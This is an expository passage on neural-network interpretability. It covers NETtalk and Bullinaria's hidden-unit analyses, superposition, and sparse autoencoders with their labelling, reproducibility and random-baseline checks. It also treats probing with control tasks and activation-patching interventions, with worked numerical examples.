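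### Vowels and meanings in language models

Researchers have found a similar arrangement of vowels in a modern language model, which also learns from text. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model trained without sound. The researchers found a component that promotes phonetic information during rhyming tasks, and used its output to map the model's vowels. The map resembled the International Phonetic Alphabet's standard vowel chart, which is arranged by tongue place and height, but with notable differences. Given Rosenberg's table, the resemblance alone doesn't show that the model has learned how people produce vowels. English spelling would supply part of the chart, and a large collection of text probably also includes rhyming verse and pronunciation guides.

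Other researchers have traced groupings by meaning to a similar source, how often words occur near one another. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes pairs of concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges meanings in a tree, and measures how co-occurrence changes with distance in that tree. It uses these statistics to explain why a model's patterns branch in a matching way, for instance from organisms into plants and animals. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) adds that such structure can survive large changes to the co-occurrence statistics, because many words contribute to it together. Deleting the most obvious clue from the training text might therefore not remove a grouping that the text as a whole supports. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) asks when groupings by meaning can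 arise without help from co-occurrence.

### Words in the wrong group

A tree of average patterns can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the network does with a particular word. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, tested several methods on a network similar to Rosenberg's. The network had a window of 13 letters, 300 hidden units and two groups of 38 output units, with one unit per phoneme in each group. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including the exceptions, as well as 98.8% of 166 invented words.

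The averages for 65 letter-sound pairs formed a sensible tree, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups, although the k pronounced /k/ fell among the silent letters. Bullinaria then clustered the patterns for individual words containing i. Most fell into a group with the long vowel of "pine" or one with the short vowel of "pick". But the long group also included "give", which was near "gibe", and the short group included "pint", which was near "tint", as well as "find", "kind" and other words in "-ind". The network pronounced all these words correctly, so anyone who used the tree to predict its pronunciation of them would have been wrong.

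*Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria's fuller account, describes a similar problem with averages. For words containing o, the averages for the different sounds appeared to be closer to one another than to the words they summarised. The 65 averages were also nearly equidistant, with a mean distance of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and Bullinaria concluded that clustering them made little sense. The exceptions in a network with 30 hidden units, about the minimum for the task, were still in the wrong groups.

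Reducing the number of dimensions did not solve this. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the patterns vary most. The first two directions separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but the first three together accounted for only 24% of the variance, and "give" was still in the wrong place. Multidimensional scaling draws a flat map that keeps the order of the distances between patterns as far as possible. It moved the exceptions towards the edges of their groups, but many remained on the wrong side.

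Bullinaria also tried discriminant analysis, in which the investigator specifies the groups in advance and searches for the direction that best separates them. With 160 words, it separated long and short i perfectly, but it did equally well when he assigned the words to two groups at random. A direction in this space has 300 adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to separate 160 points into any two groups. With all 511 examples from the training words, the real groups separated much better than random ones, but the direction failed on new words that the network classified correctly. He then adjusted the direction step by step until it classified every example correctly, but this procedure also worked with random groups. The 30-unit network was the only one in which it separated the real groups but not the random ones.

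### Using the network's own weights

The output units respond to weighted sums of the hidden activations, not to distances between hidden patterns. Suppose the patterns for "pint" and "tint" differ by 0.5 in one hidden unit and are otherwise identical. They are so close that any cluster analysis will merge them early. But if that hidden unit has a weight of 12 to the output unit for long i, the difference changes the summed input by 6, which is enough to raise the output from 0.05 to 0.95. Two other patterns might differ in a hundred hidden units and still produce nearly the same output, if the weights from those units are close to zero.

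Bullinaria therefore calculated each pattern's summed input to the output units for long and short i, and plotted the two numbers on a graph. Every word was now on the correct side of the boundary. The words nearest the boundary were mostly exceptions like "pint", words like "hive" that follow a rule but have irregular neighbours, and words like "wind" that have two pronunciations. He could also use the graph to check the directions that discriminant analysis had found. In the 300-unit network, the first direction was 113° from the one defined by the output weights, which is worse than no relation (90°). The adjusted direction was 63° from it. In the 30-unit network, the angles were 24° and 3°, respectively.

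He also damaged the network by shrinking all its weights by the same proportion. This pushed the hidden activations towards 0.5 and moved the words across the graph in roughly parallel lines. Words that had started near the boundary, mainly rare exceptions, tended to cross into the wrong region first, and the network began to pronounce them as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of mistake. Position relative to the output weights therefore helped explain which words would fail, whereas the tree had put some of the same words in the wrong group even before the damage.

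The vowel and consonant groups in NETtalk reflect real distances between average patterns, and philosophers have since argued over whether such groups carry content. Bullinaria's results mean we can't assume the output depends on those distances. His alternative was easy to apply because his network had a single hidden layer and each output unit stood for one phoneme. In a network with more layers, the weights leaving a hidden layer usually lead to units whose meaning is also unknown.

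## Separating features that share units

Bullinaria's method doesn't work in the middle of a language model, so researchers need another way to find useful directions there. Since 2023, many have trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. They usually give it many more directions than the layer has units, because the layer may store extra features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

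### Three features in two units

Take a layer with two units, whose activations can be negative as well as positive, and three features. Each feature has a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation pattern is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. One can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adding the products, and applying a rectifier to the sum. A rectifier is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0.

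| Features present | Pattern | Readings for A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is alone, it reads as exactly 1, and the rectifier removes the interference with B and C. When A and B are both present, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so A reads the same as it would alone at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the pattern is the same as when none are present.

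The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each of three features is independently present in 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. That share rises to 57% if each feature is present in half of the inputs.

Neither unit has a single clear reading here. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. But a unit can have several readings without superposition. For example, two features could have directions at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units would then respond to both features, even though two units are enough to represent both without overlap.

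*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. Small networks were trained to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and recover them with a rectifier. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present alone gives each neighbour a reading of 0.31, which a rectifier doesn't remove unless the network first subtracts a constant.

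Larger layers have room for many more features. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks use these extra directions, but warned that it was very unclear how far their toy results would generalise. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that frequent features tend to be better represented in toy models with 1,000 features. It also found that weight decay, which Hinton used to make his weights readable, changes the degree of superposition in these models.

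The toy models have a known list of features, but a trained language model does not. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, as a property people can understand, or as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. They preferred the last definition but admitted it was slightly circular.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

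A sparse autoencoder converts an activation pattern x from one layer of the network under study into a longer list z, in which most entries are 0. It then rebuilds the pattern approximately from the list. Each entry has its own direction in the layer's state space, and these directions make up a dictionary.

The encoder calculates the list. Each entry has its own weights and a constant, like a hidden unit, and a rectifier sets negative results to 0:

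z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction d by its entry's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over many recorded patterns to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original pattern and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the investigator chooses its weight, λ. Training doesn't change the network under study. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving all the activations and doubling the length of every direction.

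Suppose the dictionary contains A, B and C from the two-unit layer, and the encoder reads them as before. For A alone, the decoder rebuilds the pattern exactly and the loss is λ. For A and B together, the encoder gives each an activation of 0.5. The decoder then rebuilds the pattern at half its size, so the loss is 0.25 + λ. Activations of 1 and 1 would remove the error, but the loss would be 2λ.

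A fourth entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87), the sum of A and B, could rebuild this pattern exactly with a penalty of only λ. If A and B often occur together, the loss therefore favours an entry for the combination, even though the layer stores them as separate features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together.

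The penalty also makes activations too small. For A alone, with activation z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Several later designs limit the number of active entries in other ways.

| Variant | How it keeps most entries at 0 |
|---|---|
| ReLU | penalises the sum of the activations |
| TopK | keeps only the k largest activations for each input |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number per input can vary |
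| JumpReLU | removes activations below a threshold learned for each entry |

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that TopK needs no sparsity penalty because k directly sets the number of active entries. Both TopK and JumpReLU are in current use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how language models choose which language to write in, uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama.

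### Labelling the entries

A dictionary entry is a learned direction rather than a single hidden unit, but researchers label it the way they once labeled units, by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Since dictionaries often have tens of thousands of entries, researchers usually use language models to label them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected up to 15 passages that strongly activated an entry and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what the passages shared. A second GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the entry. Half of the passages activated it, at various strengths, and the other half were random passages that did not. The score is the proportion of correct predictions, so guessing scores about 0.5.

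A label can do well on this test and still be too broad. If an entry responds only to the word "small", predictions based on the label "adjectives of size" will usually be right, because few random passages contain "tiny" or "enormous".

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a dictionary entry for Gemma-2-9B whose label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. The entry separated English sentences that contained the phrase from those that did not with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the entry was most active for English and completely inactive for French, so it responded to an English phrase and not to living rooms in general. Another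 entry detected Italian subjects very well (AUC 0.989), but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

### Early results and the random-network test

In 2023, Anthropic researchers and an independent group trained sparse autoencoders on small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and found readable entries for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Some researchers hoped eventually to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie. The early studies showed that the method could produce readable entries at scale, but it was less clear how much of this readability came from what the models had learned.

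Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on models with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random models had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes leaving the embeddings unchanged. An embedding is the vector that represents a token (a word or piece of a word) at the input. As a control, they ran the trained models with a new random vector for each occurrence of each token.

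The dictionaries were 64 times as large as the layers, with 32 entries active at a time. A language model labelled 100 entries from each, and the researchers tested how well the labels identified the tokens that activated them. The control scored close to chance, but in many settings, especially for larger models, random and trained models had similar scores. The gap between them was wider for the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

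A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, much as an untrained NETtalk would respond consistently to the middle letter, so a dictionary entry can pick out that token without the network having learned anything. In the examples that most activated one entry from a fully randomised model, the active token was always "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic label described the entry as being about people or things with authority over something.

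Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these entries had accurate labels. In random models, entries tended to respond to one token or a few, even in later layers. An accurate label is therefore better evidence of learning when the entry responds to many different words than when it responds to only one. Heap and colleagues object to using the average label score as evidence that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that the autoencoders learn nothing.

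Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, the directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. This second version had a label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It rebuilt activations almost as well, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%.

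Directions in the 37-degree version can still be partly learned, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Completely fixed directions explained only 58% of the variance. Learning the directions therefore improves reconstruction considerably, though the label scores change little with how far the directions move.

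### One network, several dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights, set by a seed, and its dictionary depends on them. Autoencoders trained with different seeds can therefore produce different dictionaries even when the network, layer and training text are the same. In the NETtalk comparison, the networks themselves had different weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of the second-smallest Pythia model. They paired the entries one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by dictionary direction gave the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of entries met both conditions. With nine autoencoders, about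 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, 30% of entries were shared.

The overlap between dictionaries increased with more training and decreased with dictionary size. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Entries that appeared in more dictionaries had better labels on average, but some unmatched entries also had very good ones. One unmatched entry, with a label score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the entry paired with it in the other dictionary was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

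*Position* (2025) gives conditions under which two TopK autoencoders must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the entries. One condition is that they reach the lowest possible reconstruction error. This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, who attribute their results to the many local optima of the loss, solutions that no small change improves. A better training method might therefore help, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports one that was more consistent than TopK across three seeds.

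Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the strongest reply on seed dependence. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and checked how often each entry reappeared. Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. That average isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model and dictionary size differed and a match required only similar dictionary directions.

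Removing some of the stable entries, the ones that kept reappearing, did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable entries, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it continued from the rebuilt activations. The researchers removed more unstable entries to allow for their lower activity. Stable entries also tended to have more abstract explanations. "Phrase" appeared in 32% of explanations for stable entries and 4.1% of those for unstable entries, while "substring" appeared in 11.3% and 38.9%.

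The unstable entries were not simply noise, because as a group they covered much the same subspace in every run. Two people can similarly describe a flat surface with different pairs of axes, and neither pair is the right one. If a network uses a whole plane of directions, different dictionaries may divide it differently, and an investigator who treats each entry as a separate feature will see a disagreement that comes from the dictionaries rather than the network.

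### Do dictionary features beat simpler methods?

Kantamneni and colleagues argued that if dictionaries reveal the concepts a model uses, they should help with a practical task. They chose probing, or training a classifier to predict a property from activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on questions such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the dictionary entries, usually 16 or 128, that differed most between the two answers. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to Gemma-2-9B's activations.

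To avoid choosing winners with hindsight, the researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, first from the standard methods alone and then with the dictionary classifiers added. The dictionary classifiers were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average performance on test data. They gave no overall advantage with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text.

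The choice of baseline made a large difference. When both kinds of classifier used only the last token of each text, the dictionary version won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting it use every token raised this to 19.6%, but giving the standard methods a good way to use every token lowered it to 8.7%. The team also compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones.

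This is evidence against using dictionaries for classification, but weaker evidence against their features being real. The encoder calculates its entries from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. A classifier with enough examples can find the relevant direction without a dictionary. The researchers had expected dictionaries to help most when examples were scarce, so their failure to help there is stronger evidence.

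One result favoured the dictionary. An entry that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and by majority vote about 25% were mislabelled. On those sentences, a classifier using this single entry did considerably better than logistic regression, though logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset had errors.

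### Adding and removing features

A dictionary direction can also be a tool for changing a model's behaviour. To steer with entry j, an investigator adds a multiple of its direction to the activations. To remove its contribution, the investigator subtracts it:

steered pattern = x + c · d_j

pattern with entry j removed = x − z_j d_j

The layer's other features remain, along with whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Steering can still have side effects if features overlap. In the two-unit layer, for example, adding A at strength 1 when only B is present lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.5.

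Attempts to control models with dictionary features have had mixed results. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites studies that used these features to change refusals and to choose between sources of knowledge, and concludes that such directions can "sometimes" control a model. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one study in which removing features worked better than other methods for preventing a model from writing a certain kind of code, and another in which holding features at chosen values worked less well than other methods for removing knowledge about bioweapons.

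Korznikov and colleagues tested whether successful editing shows that a dictionary has found the right features. Their benchmark transferred selected entries from one city to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. A fully trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.72 to 0.74 across most sparsity levels. Fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and directions that stayed within 37 degrees of their random starting directions scored up to 0.78. However, the benchmark also used training to select which entries to transfer. With tens of thousands to choose from, training could find a combination that worked even if no single entry corresponded to a country.

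Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested single features more strictly, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, recorded the change in the model's output, and did the same with its closest match from an autoencoder trained with a different seed. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second dictionary had fixed random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained features.

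For two removals to have the same effect at the layer itself, the features need similar directions and must be active in the same places, at similar strengths. Li combines these into one error:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ the cosine between the features' activations across the image patches, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. An error of 0.25 corresponds to a difference of half the first change. The lowest possible error for given c and ρ is 1 − (cρ)², so passing at this level requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two features with a direction cosine of only 0.7, which would count as a match for Gerasimov and colleagues, have an error of at least 0.51 even if they are active in exactly the same places.

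Li's results are good evidence that some dictionary features are not just products of the random seed, since independent runs found features with nearly the same effect. The zeros in the controls are less surprising, because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions will almost never be close to a learned one. The study has no untrained image model for comparison, so some of the repeated features could reflect regularities in the images that any network would preserve.

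### Known feature lists and learned dictionaries

Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose the features of NETtalk's output layer before training. With a learned dictionary, the investigator chooses the number of entries and how many can be active at once, and training determines what each entry responds to. The investigator's choices can change the kind of thing an entry stands for.

Suppose an investigator had the target patterns for NETtalk's 21 feature units but not the designers' table, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. With 21 entries, one per feature, the autoencoder could rebuild every pattern exactly. The code for /b/ would use the entries for labial, stop and voiced, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 3λ. With 60 entries, the autoencoder could have one per phoneme. The direction for /b/ would then have 1/√3 in each of the same three positions, and its activation would be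 √3, for a penalty of only 1.73λ.

The same reduction in loss applies to every phoneme with more than one feature, so once the dictionary has enough entries, the loss favours using one for each phoneme. The loss of a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 and 60 entries would favour the same solution. Every entry in either dictionary could be labelled correctly, but the larger dictionary might have no entry for voicing, even though the designers gave voicing its own unit.

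Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem in language models, where an entry for words starting with L may stay inactive for "lion" because a more specific entry for that word activates instead. The label "starts with L" would then be wrong for exactly the words that have their own entries.

When researchers know the true features, they can check how many of them a dictionary recovers. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three features with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%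 of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

These artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real features. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used real models' activation patterns for sentences, along with a list of known concepts, such as "actor" as the subject or "see" as the verb. It compared TopK autoencoders with autoencoders whose training also rewarded matches between entries and the listed concepts. As expected, the TopK entries matched the concepts less well. The other autoencoders had an advantage closer to NETtalk's, because the investigators had specified what their entries should stand for.

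### What a good label supports

One of Paulo and Belrose's entries is labeled "adverbs that express frequency", with a score of 0.94. The other dictionary has a close match with almost the same label and a score of 0.99. This supports the prediction that, on similar text, the entry will usually be active for words like "often" and "sometimes". The match also makes it unlikely that the entry is an accident of one training run. But the label doesn't establish that the entry works in other languages, that the model had to learn the distinction, or that later layers use it.

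The label also doesn't provide a standard for identifying errors, whereas the designers' table does for NETtalk's output units. If the entry for adverbs of frequency is active for "Tuesday", the model may have misread the word, or the label may be too narrow. The investigator can't tell which from the passages that produced the label, because they show what the entry responds to, not what it should respond to.

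## Decoding a feature and testing whether the network uses it

An investigator who already has a property in mind can look for it without a dictionary by training a classifier, called a probe, on a layer's activation patterns and testing it on new inputs. If the probe does well, the layer contains enough information to recover the property. To find out whether the network uses that information, the investigator has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

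### A probe for voicing

Suppose someone wants to know whether NETtalk's hidden layer distinguishes voiced consonants from unvoiced ones. They run the network over many words, record the 80 hidden activations for each consonant, and label each pattern 1 for voiced or 0 for unvoiced. A linear probe has one weight for each hidden unit and a constant:

p(voiced) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₈₀h₈₀ + b)))

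Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network's alone.

This probe would almost certainly succeed, because NETtalk already contains one. The voiced output unit takes a weighted sum of the same 80 activations and passes it through the same sigmoid. In the network that Dietterich and colleagues tested, this unit was highly accurate on new words.

Rosenberg's version has no voiced unit, so a probe for voicing would be less certain to succeed there. But success still wouldn't show that the network had learned about voicing, because the letters carry much of the information. Almost every b or d that stands for a sound is voiced, and almost every p or k is unvoiced. A probe trained directly on the 203 input units would therefore do well, and a probe on the hidden layer of an untrained network might too, so both are useful baselines.

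The letter s is a harder case because it is unvoiced in "bus" and voiced in "his". If a probe trained only on patterns for s could tell voiced from unvoiced s in new words, the letter itself could not explain the result. The neighbouring letters could still explain it, and the probe would not show whether the hidden layer had combined them into anything useful or merely passed them along.

### Control tasks

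A more flexible probe, such as a small network with its own hidden layer, can find information that a linear probe would miss, but it can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if the activations still determine the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted which of 45 parts of speech each word had. For comparison, they made up a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined

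selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beat the linear one by 0.1 percentage points on the real task, but by more than 20 on the random one. Its high score on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could have memorised most of the answers. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make the word easier to identify.

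Other researchers soon questioned the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random task is unlike language, because an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn.

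*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting method scored 74.5% on a random-tag task, which would have made it the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The control is valid only if activations can't contain information about the random labels, but they do when each label depends on the word and the activations identify that word.

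The same difficulty would arise with NETtalk. If an investigator gave each of the 26 letters a random label, a linear probe could learn the labels perfectly from any hidden layer that kept the letters distinct. Voicing is harder to predict because s and "th" are sometimes voiced and sometimes not, so the probe might score lower on voicing than on the random labels, which would make selectivity negative. That result would show that the layer preserves the letters, not that the probe was too powerful.

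Researchers nevertheless still use control tasks regularly. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random tags as Hewitt and Liang did, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. The review's claim that high selectivity indicates that the activations "genuinely" encode the property is too strong, because a selective voicing probe might still rely on the neighbouring letters.

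Some recent controls target a specific shortcut like this one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. The equivalent for NETtalk would be to shuffle the voicing labels among patterns for the same letter.

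### Four ways to change a pattern

A probe reads the network's activations without changing them. To test whether the network uses a feature, an investigator pauses the computation at a layer, changes the activation pattern h, and runs the later layers on the changed pattern. The simplest change is to remove a unit by setting its activation to 0 or to its average.

To remove a direction v of length 1, the investigator subtracts the pattern's projection on it:

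h′ = h − (h · v)v

Swapping, which researchers also call activation patching, uses two inputs. The investigator records activations from a source input and puts them in place of the matching activations for a base input. The swap can involve the whole pattern, one unit, or one direction:

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v)v

The investigator can also add a multiple of v, as in steering with dictionary features. In a layer of two units, the base pattern might be (0.9, 0.7), the source pattern (0.2, 0.3) and v = (0.6, 0.8).

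| Change to the base pattern | New pattern |
|---|---|
| remove unit 1 | (0, 0.7) |
| remove direction v | (0.24, −0.18) |
| swap unit 1 | (0.2, 0.7) |
| swap along v | (0.46, 0.11) |
| add −0.5v | (0.6, 0.3) |

Removing a direction tests whether the network depends on it, but swapping in the direction's value from another input tests a more specific prediction, because that input determines how the output should change. If the direction carries voicing, swapping its value from "bet" into "pet" should produce a /b/, whereas removing it might only make the output unreliable.

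### A test for NETtalk's vowels and consonants

NETtalk's hidden-unit activation patterns formed separate groups for vowels and consonants, but the grouping alone doesn't show that the network's output depends on the vowel-consonant distinction. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged the weights at random, which can't isolate the effect of one distinction. Neither their paper nor Rosenberg's reports a test that does, though one would be easy to run.

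The direction v runs from the average hidden pattern for consonants to the average for vowels, and m is the midpoint between the two averages. For each letter in a set of new words, the test sets the hidden pattern's component along v to its value at m, leaves the rest of the pattern unchanged, and computes the output. Using the midpoint keeps the activity that vowels and consonants have in common.

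NETtalk has only one hidden layer, so we can calculate the effect on any output unit from its weights w:

change in summed input = (m − h · v) × (w · v)

As an invented example, suppose the hidden pattern for the p in "pet" is 1 below the midpoint. Suppose also that w · v is −3 for the stop unit and 2 for the high unit, which marks a high vowel.

| Position along v | Stop unit | High unit | Best guess |
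|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.88 | 0.05 | /p/ |
| midpoint | 0.27 | 0.27 | tie |
| same distance on the vowel side | 0.02 | 0.73 | vowel of "bit" |

The tie arises because "labial" and "front 1" are the same unit. The code for /p/ is labial and stop, and the code for the vowel of "bit" is front 1 and high. If v affects only the distinction between vowels and consonants, moving other consonants to the vowel side should also leave their position units on. A /t/ should then tend to become the vowel of "but", and a /k/ that of "book" or "bought". These errors would be much stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy.

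Well-trained networks rarely confused vowels with consonants, so an increase in these errors would be easy to detect. They often confused the two "th" sounds, which gives a useful comparison.

| Type of error | If the output depends on v | If it does not | If the change disrupts the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| vowel for consonant, or the reverse | large increase | little change | increase |
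| one "th" for the other | little change | little change | increase |
| one vowel for a similar vowel | little change | little change | increase |

The investigator should repeat the test with random directions, moving each pattern by the same distance. They should also check the silent e in "gave" and the y in "happy" separately. If v mainly separates vowel letters from consonant letters, these cases will fall on the wrong side for their sounds.

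In the standard network, an effect is likely because the designers gave vowels their own output units for height and stress. The test would be more informative on Rosenberg's version, where no output unit stands for anything that vowels share. In Bullinaria's similar network, the first direction he found for separating long and short i was far from the one the output weights used, so the test could find no effect.

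### How interventions mislead

A changed pattern may be one that the network never produces. In the two-unit example, removing v gave unit 2 an activation of −0.18, which is impossible for a sigmoid unit. Setting the projection to an average value, such as 0.7, instead of 0 would give (0.66, 0.38). Both activations are within range, but that combination might still never occur. If the output changes, it may be because the later layers received an unfamiliar pattern.

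*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grant and colleagues separate harmless cases of this kind, where the unusual part of the pattern has no effect on the rest of the network, from pernicious ones, where it activates mechanisms that normal inputs would leave inactive. One precaution is to compare the size of a change with the differences between real inputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps, partly because they make this comparison possible.

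Removing something the network uses may also have little effect, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the network ignored what was removed. Earlier studies that *Parasite Features* cites found that later parts of a language model can compensate when researchers remove a component. NETtalk has no later hidden layer to do this, but other directions in the same layer might carry the same distinction.

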